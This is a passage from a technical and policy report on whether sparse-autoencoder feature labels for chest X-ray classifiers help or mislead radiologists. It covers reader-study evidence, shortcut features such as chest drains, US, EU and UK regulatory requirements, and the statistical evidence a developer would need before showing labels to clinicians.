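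The trial also suggests that clinicians may not notice a bad explanation when the diagnosis is right. Radiologists in the reasoning group followed correct diagnoses 94.0 per cent of the time when the explanation contained errors and 90.8 per cent of the time when it did not. A wrong feature label beside a correct score could also go unnoticed, and a radiologist who had seen it on many correctly diagnosed films might come to rely on it.

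Making explanations easy to check may help. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) recorded where people looked while they read chest films with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, people with checkable explanations looked back and forth between the advice and the film more often, and spent longer on the film. They also rejected more of the wrong advice, but the study reports this difference only descriptively.

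### Why a fluent label may be harder to reject than a heatmap

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant comparison. In it, 85 doctors and medical students, trained to read chest films but mostly not specialists, assessed 80 films each. An AI suggested one finding per film and was right 70 per cent of the time. Each participant saw 20 films with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

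Participants liked the written explanations best and the heatmaps least. They thought the model with heatmaps was 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, though the researchers had made all the models equally accurate. But when the AI was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants did best with text. Both findings are consistent with text making people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

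Participants were also 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with a wrong AI suggestion when its text explanation was mostly correct than when it had no explanation. An accurate label could have the same effect if it described something that was really on the film but didn't justify the diagnosis.

Kayser and colleagues tested sentences about individual images, so applying their result to feature labels is an inference. With a heatmap over the lower right chest, the radiologist has to work out what it means, and one who finds nothing there may well discount it. The label "collapsed lung" makes a specific claim in the words a colleague would use, but doesn't say where to look. It describes what usually activates a feature, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a finding on this patient's X-ray. On the other hand, two words may persuade less than a well-written sentence. *Augmentation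 or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language increases uncritical acceptance, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) calls this problem the "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations create unwarranted trust, even when the advice they explain is wrong.

### What a clinician would need from a label

No trial has tested a complete design for showing labels to clinicians. The requirements below follow from the reader studies and from the ways labels fail.

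A label should use the specialty's own vocabulary and name something a clinician can look for. A radiologist can check "chest drain" against the film in a second or two, but can do little with "linear density with associated changes". But familiar words make a wrong label sound right, so a label needs to be shown with the evidence for it.

The most useful evidence is probably a few example images, some that activate the feature and some that don't. The active images should include moderate activations as well as the strongest. The inactive ones should be hard cases, such as an untreated pneumothorax with no chest drain when a feature that responds to drains has been labelled "collapsed lung".

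Reader studies give some support for showing examples. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, only two studies had positive results on resisting wrong outputs, and both used designs that made clinicians compare. One showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. The other showed 10 clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis. The review's largest study of example-based explanations had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts. Kayser and colleagues found that text and a heatmap together misled people less than text alone, which favours putting the label next to a heatmap for the film being read.

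Clinicians also need an error rate that answers their question. A radiologist who sees a label on the screen wants to know how often films with that label really show the finding, which F1 doesn't reveal. Even the right percentage can mislead if it covers all patients together. Take the hospital with 1,000 films from the discussion of shortcuts, where a feature that responds to drains has the label "collapsed lung":

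| What the developer could report | Result |
|---|---|
| Films with the label that do show a collapsed lung | 80 of 90 (89%) |
| Treated pneumothoraces on which the label appears | 80 of 80 |
| Untreated pneumothoraces on which the label appears | 0 of 20 |
| Films with a drain but no collapsed lung on which the label appears | 10 of 10 |

The third row shows that the label never appears on the films where radiologists most need it, although the first row alone would reassure most of them.

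The screen should show when a feature has no reliable label. In the earlier example of a treated patient with a pneumothorax score of 2.3, the feature labelled "collapsed lung" contributed only 0.3. If nobody could label the other feature reliably, the screen should read "collapsed lung, 0.3; no reliable label, 2.0". For a model like MAIRA-2, where fewer than 2 per cent of labels scored above 0.75, most entries might read "no reliable label". That would be disappointing, but a radiologist would know to rely on the film.

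Finally, clinicians need a list of findings that no label covers. Without it, a radiologist who sees labels for fluid, pacemakers and pneumothorax might assume that the classifier also checked for free air under the diaphragm and found none. The classifier may never have learned to score free air, or it may score it using a feature that a frequency filter excluded from labelling. The list should distinguish these cases, because the classifier gives the radiologist no help with free air in the first case and unlabelled help in the second.

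### The workstation and the approval committee

A radiologist can't read all this for every film. In Kayser and colleagues' study, the average decision took 36.0 seconds without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with text and a heatmap. The extra seven seconds per film would add about 12 minutes to a list of 100. More detail can also make decisions worse. In one of the better studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 28 clinicians assessed possible breast cancers with increasingly detailed explanations, and were less accurate with the more detailed ones than with the simplest.

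The screen should therefore show very little, perhaps the label, the marked region and a warning if much of the score comes from features without a reliable label. The examples and error rates could be one click away. A label that failed on hard cases shouldn't appear, since a busy reader is unlikely to open the page explaining why it is unreliable.

A clinician on the hospital's approval committee has days rather than seconds to decide, and the decision affects every patient whose film goes through the classifier. The committee needs the full list of labels, the share of each score that the labels cover, the error rates on the hospital's own films and a list of the findings that no label covers. It should also ask how clinicians behave when the classifier is wrong. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a systematic review, advises treating explanations as information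 to support decisions rather than as proof that a model is safe.

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), 10 radiologists staged lung cancers with a simulated AI, and all three types of explanation made them more willing to adopt it than a version with none. If any explanation has this effect, a demonstration full of plausible labels could persuade a committee to approve a classifier without showing that the classifier is accurate or the labels are right. Explanations may also change little once a system is in use. When one emergency department gave 45 physicians AI predictions with heatmaps for chest X-rays of suspected COVID-19 pneumonia, the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

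The committee could also approve a classifier but keep its labels off the radiologists' screens, using them only to help decide what to test. Radiologists would then not see wrong labels while reading films, but a wrong label that seemed reassuring could still lead the committee to skip a test.

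## What do regulators require, and what evidence would a label need?

No regulator in the United States, the European Union or the UK appears to require developers to explain what a classifier's internal features respond to. Regulators want clear information for users and evidence that the device works for its stated purpose, and the EU will also require human oversight. Developers can still include labels in an application or show them to clinicians, but the labels would then need their own evidence.

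### The United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for sale in the US, including diagnostic software. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on devices that contain AI. According to Al-Faruque's *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (2025), the 67-page draft covers a product's whole life, including its user interface, risks and data. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) adds that the draft recommends what developers should include in their applications. According to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA increasingly expects developers to describe the model's architecture, test it on representative populations, address bias and monitor performance after sale. An architecture description explains how the model's layers fit together, but it need not explain what any feature responds to.

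The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA has made finishing it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). The FDA had put it on a lower-priority list the year before. Knobbe Martens, another law firm, points out that even final guidance creates no legally enforceable duties, although it describes the agency's current thinking.

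The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a developer submit a plan for how it will modify a device and assess each modification. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application each time.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper is not even draft guidance. It proposes testing a device's knowledge and safety on benchmarks, then confirming its performance under clinical conditions. A classifier that returns fixed scores isn't generative, and most labelling programs write their labels once, before release. But a product that wrote a new label for each film would contain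 a generative model, so the FDA's eventual approach to such models could apply to it.

### International principles and the UK

The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, issued its own version in January 2025. One of the 2021 principles is that developers should consider whether people can interpret a model's outputs, and should focus on how well clinicians perform with the model rather than on the model alone.

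The three regulators' 2024 transparency principles come closest to requiring explanations, though they are not law. They define transparency as communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached an output. A developer that can't explain the logic can therefore still follow the principles.

The MHRA has shown more interest in interpretability than most regulators. Its 2022 plan to reform medical software rules included an interpretability project called Glass Box. The UK's device regulations, which date from 2002, do not require an explanation of learned features. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK officials were still discussing how to regulate generative AI products in October 2026.

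### The European Union

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers diagnostic software. Manufacturers must provide clinical evidence that a device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The software must also give repeatable and reliable results. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence before the product can be sold. The regulation doesn't specifically require an explanation of how the software reaches a result.

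The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, confirms that AI-enabled medical devices can fall into this category, and a classifier that needs a notified body's approval generally does. Three of the Act's articles matter most for labels:

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions describe accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, give information relevant to explaining the output. |
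| 14, human oversight | The people overseeing the system can understand its limitations, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, interpret its output correctly and override it. |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | The system performs at an appropriate level throughout its life and resists errors and attacks. |

None of these articles mentions neurons or learned features. A developer could plausibly comply by providing clear instructions, good test results and perhaps a heatmap. Labels might help users interpret an output, but labels that made clinicians more likely to accept wrong scores would work against Article 14. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only for a separate list of uses, such as emergency triage, and not for a classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

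These duties do not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them by a year. A classifier first sold before that date can stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

The duties could also change. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit certain requirements of the Act because product laws such as the Medical Device Regulation already give equal protection. It can limit the requirements in Articles 13 to 15, among others.

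MedTech Europe (2026), a trade association, had argued for putting the AI requirements into the device regulations to avoid overlapping duties. The Omnibus took that approach for machinery but not for medical devices. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would extend it to devices, as St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*. If lawmakers adopt it, most of the AI Act, including Articles 13 to 15, would stop applying to devices directly. The EU would then have to write corresponding requirements into device law.

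### Is clinical validation enough?

Some critics think regulators are right not to demand explanations. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and many treatments with a convincing theory turned out to be useless or harmful. On this view, a hospital learns more from a careful test of a classifier's accuracy than from an account of how it works.

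Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods are unlikely to help clinicians judge individual decisions, and that thorough validation, including on data from other hospitals, is a more direct route to safety. The reader studies, in which explanations rarely helped clinicians reject wrong outputs, mostly support this view.

Labels can help a developer decide which groups of patients to validate a classifier on. Ten yes-or-no properties, such as sex, use of a portable X-ray machine and presence of a chest drain, divide patients into 1,024 groups. Testing 300 films from each group would take 307,200 films, and some combinations would hardly ever occur. The developer therefore has to choose a few groups, and can only base them on properties that somebody has thought of. If a label unexpectedly mentions a wrist tag or a particular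 make of scanner, the developer can add patients whose films have that property to the validation study as a separate group.

Peng and colleagues argue for this use in general. They discuss a comparison that tested a language model's autoencoder features on 113 detection tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The features did no better than a simple detector, even when examples were scarce. After results like these, a Google DeepMind team made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues respond that each of these tasks began with a concept someone had already named.

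This reply doesn't rebut the critics' main point. A label can suggest which group to test, but the validation result shows whether the classifier is safe to use on that group. Reviewing errors can also reveal failures without labels, which is how a radiologist found the chest drain problem. No published study seems to have shown that labels find failures in a clinical classifier that a review of its errors would miss. Using labels to plan tests is still reasonable, because a wrong suggestion does little harm. A label that a clinician sees beside a score needs much stronger evidence.

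### An assessment framework from FDA scientists

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scorecard for each method of explaining medical imaging AI. The scorecard would describe the method's purpose, users and known failures, and report how it performs on four criteria. All four researchers work at the FDA's device centre, but the paper states that it does not represent FDA policy.

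They demonstrated the framework with heatmaps on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. The model had learned to find lesions with a radius of 7 millimetres in fatty breast tissue, and they made the task harder by testing it on 5-millimetre lesions. They compared two heatmap methods. Eigen CAM highlights the main patterns in a layer's internal numbers, and Ablation CAM removes parts of the model to measure how much each one matters.

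| Criterion | Test on the mammograms | Equivalent for a feature label |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Change the radiation dose or rotate the image, then compare heatmaps | Rerun the labelling, and check that small changes to a film don't switch the feature on or off |
| Plausibility | Measure how well the heatmap overlaps the lesion | Ask experts whether the labelled finding is a sensible reason for the diagnosis |
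| Fidelity | Scramble parts of the model or hide the highlighted area | Check that the label predicts the feature's activation and that the feature affects the score |
| Usefulness | Not tested | Compare clinicians' decisions with and without the label |

The heatmaps changed noticeably with dose and rotation even when the model's accuracy was stable. One example rotates the mammogram by 50 degrees, far more than a patient's normal movement would. Ablation CAM overlapped the lesions better than Eigen CAM did. Hiding the area Ablation CAM highlighted also reduced the model's accuracy, whereas hiding Eigen CAM's area did not, so Eigen CAM had probably highlighted areas the model didn't need.

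With synthetic images, the team knew exactly where each lesion was, but the results may not carry over to real patients. Lago and colleagues acknowledge that hiding part of an image can reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to how the model classifies images. They set no pass marks, leaving developers to justify a threshold for each task. They consider the four criteria a starting point for other kinds of explanation, including concept-based ones, but they tested only heatmaps.

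The order of the tests could cause a problem for labels. An explanation has to pass on consistency, plausibility and fidelity before clinicians test its usefulness, which saves their time. But if a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains, the correct label "chest drain" would fail on plausibility, because experts would call a drain a poor reason to diagnose a collapsed lung. Lago and colleagues recognise that an implausible explanation can correctly describe a flawed model, and they recommend measuring plausibility and fidelity separately. Rejecting implausible explanations may make sense when choosing what to show clinicians, but a developer looking for shortcuts should keep them.

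### An evidence file for labels

No regulator has published a list of the evidence a feature label needs. The table below combines the framework's criteria with the known ways labels fail. Its evidence requirements increase as the consequences of a wrong label become more serious.

| Evidence | Developer looking for faults | Regulator or hospital committee | Label shown to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
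| Defined claim | A working description | One for each label cited | One for each label shown |
| Blinded expert checks | About ten films | Unseen films from several sites | The same, with enough hard cases |
| Repeatability | One rerun | Several reruns | Several reruns, plus small changes to films |
| Tests of effect | For labels worth following up | For each label cited | For each label, by patient group |
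| Must-not-miss findings | Keep a log of discarded features | Full list and log | Short list on the screen |
| Reader study | Not needed | Needed if clinicians will see labels | Needed |
| Relabelling after an update | Before using the labels again | Before submitting or relying on them | Before release |

An expert can reject a badly wrong label after only a few films. Ten correct results in a row are still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 26 per cent, but that is enough certainty for deciding what to investigate next.

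### What exactly does the label claim?

The label "chest drain" could mean that the film shows a drain, that the feature detects drains in general, or that a drain raised the score. Each claim needs a different test, so the developer must state which one it is making. A testable claim might be that when the label appears on an adult's frontal chest film, the film shows a chest drain, with an error rate below 1 per cent.

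The claim should also name the classifier version, the hospitals and the types of scanner. A separate claim about the score might be that switching the feature off lowers the pneumothorax score by at least 0.5 on most films where the feature is active. Testing the two claims separately would let a committee see when a label describes the film correctly but doesn't explain the score.

### How many films should experts check?

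Suppose a label is wrong on 1 per cent of the films on which it appears. The chance that 300 independent checks would find no errors is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

or just under 5 per cent. If experts do find no errors in 300 checks, the developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 per cent. A handy approximation, often called the rule of three, is that no errors in $n$ checks puts the upper limit at about $3/n$.

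Even one error makes a difference:

| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate after 300 checks | Checks needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

The developer has to fix the number of checks in advance, because it would overstate its confidence if it kept adding films after each error until the limit fell to 1 per cent.

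The checks also have to be independent. If the label tends to be right or wrong on all of a patient's films together, three films from each of 100 patients could amount to only 100 checks, and the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3 per cent. Spreading 300 checks across five hospitals is better than taking them all from one. But with 60 films from each, a hospital where the checks found no errors could still have an error rate of nearly 5 per cent.

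These 300 films test only whether the label is right when it appears. To find out how often it fails to appear when it should, experts would need another 300 films that show a chest drain. If the feature is active on 1 film in 2,000, collecting the first set of 300 would mean searching about 600,000 films.

A classifier with 50 labelled features would need 15,000 checks for the first test alone. At 30 seconds each, that is 125 hours for every expert who reads the full set. The 95 per cent confidence applies to each label separately, so to be 95 per cent confident that all 50 are below the 1 per cent limit, the developer would need about 690 error-free checks per label.

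A large sample doesn't help if it contains the wrong films. Suppose a feature responds to chest drains but is labelled "collapsed lung". A test on 300 films of treated pneumothorax would find no errors, because every film shows both a drain and a collapsed lung. The calculation would then put the upper limit on the error rate at 1 per cent, even though the label is wrong. The sample has to include films with a drain but no collapsed lung. The developer should report the result for those films separately, along with how often the label appears on untreated pneumothoraces.

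If a feature appears to track race, a developer needs data on patients' race to test this. The European Union's Omnibus lets developers of high-risk AI process such sensitive data to detect bias when no other data would work. The conditions include strictly controlling access to the data and deleting it once the bias is corrected.

### Repeatability and effect

As evidence of repeatability, the file should include how often labels from separate runs disagree on the same test films, particularly on hard cases. It should also include the share of cited features that reappear when the developer retrains the autoencoder.

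A label on a clinician's screen also has to stay the same when the film changes slightly. Suppose a slight rotation leaves the pneumothorax score at 0.9 but changes the label from "collapsed lung" to "chest drain". A radiologist could then see the same result for apparently different reasons on two films taken a minute apart. The developer can measure how often this happens by slightly rotating or darkening stored films, which avoids exposing patients to more radiation.

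The tests of effect should show how much each score falls when the developer switches the feature off, compared with switching off random features. The file needs separate figures for treated and untreated patients and should state how much of the score comes from features without a reliable label.

### Findings that no label covers

The evidence file should include the radiologists' list of findings that the classifier must not miss, even when no label mentions them. For each finding, a regulator could ask for the classifier's measured accuracy, the best-matching feature and what happened to that feature:

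| Finding | Best-matching feature | What a reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Labelled | Results for untreated cases |
| Free air under the diaphragm | Discarded as too rare | The log entry, and the match before and after the filter |
| Feeding tube in the lung | None found | Direct tests of the classifier on films with this finding |

The entries in this example are invented. In all three cases, the classifier's accuracy on the finding matters more than the label. The log of discarded features helps a reviewer judge whether the listed labels fairly represent the classifier.

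The instructions should state plainly if a finding is outside the classifier's intended use, because a missing label would otherwise look like a negative result.

### The reader study

If clinicians will see the labels, a study needs to test how the labels affect their decisions. Lago and colleagues suggest having clinicians do the task with and without the explanation, to see whether it makes them more accurate or faster. In a study of labels, clinicians should see the classifier's score both times, so that improvements due to the score aren't attributed to the labels.

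The study needs plenty of films on which the classifier is wrong. Suppose clinicians accept 30 per cent of wrong scores without labels, and the developer hopes that labels will reduce this to 20 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the study needs about 290 decisions about wrong scores in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.8)}{(0.3 - 0.2)^2} \approx 290$$

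If each clinician saw ten wrong scores, the study would need at least 29 clinicians per group, and more in practice because decisions by the same clinician are not independent. Most published reader studies are much smaller. The study should also include wrong labels beside correct scores.

The developer has to test the screen that clinicians will use. In one experiment that Lago and colleagues cite, people took 140 per cent longer to answer questions when they saw structured explanations of an image. Adding interactive arrows cut response times and raised accuracy by 30 per cent each. Testing labels on a plain slide could therefore give the wrong idea of how they would work in a busy reading room.

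Before showing labels to anyone, a hospital could generate them in the background during normal work and compare them with radiologists' findings. Mondaq lists this method, called shadow deployment, among the kinds of clinical evidence in the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI. It would reveal many wrong labels without affecting patients, but it can't measure how clinicians respond to the labels, because they don't see them.

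### After an update

Retraining a classifier changes its weights, so feature 283 in the new version may respond to something different from feature 283 in the old one. The developer should treat the old labels as out of date until it has tested them on the new version. Running the same films through both versions is a quick way to find features that have obviously changed, but it could miss a change in a rare feature, since a thousand ordinary films may contain no example of what activates it.

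A feature's label can remain accurate while the feature's effect on the score changes. Suppose a developer retrains a classifier with more films of untreated pneumothorax, and the drain feature's contribution to the score falls from 2 points to 0.5. "Chest drain" still describes the feature, but a screen or instruction leaflet that gives the old contribution is wrong. The developer therefore has to retest the feature's effect as well as repeat the expert checks.

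In the US, a developer could include this work in its change control plan. The plan would state which modifications trigger relabelling, which films the developer will use and what result each label must achieve. It should also cover changes to the autoencoder or the labelling model, which can alter the displayed labels without changing any diagnosis. If the new labels fail, the developer could release the updated classifier with the labels switched off, provided the reader study showed that clinicians do at least as well without them.
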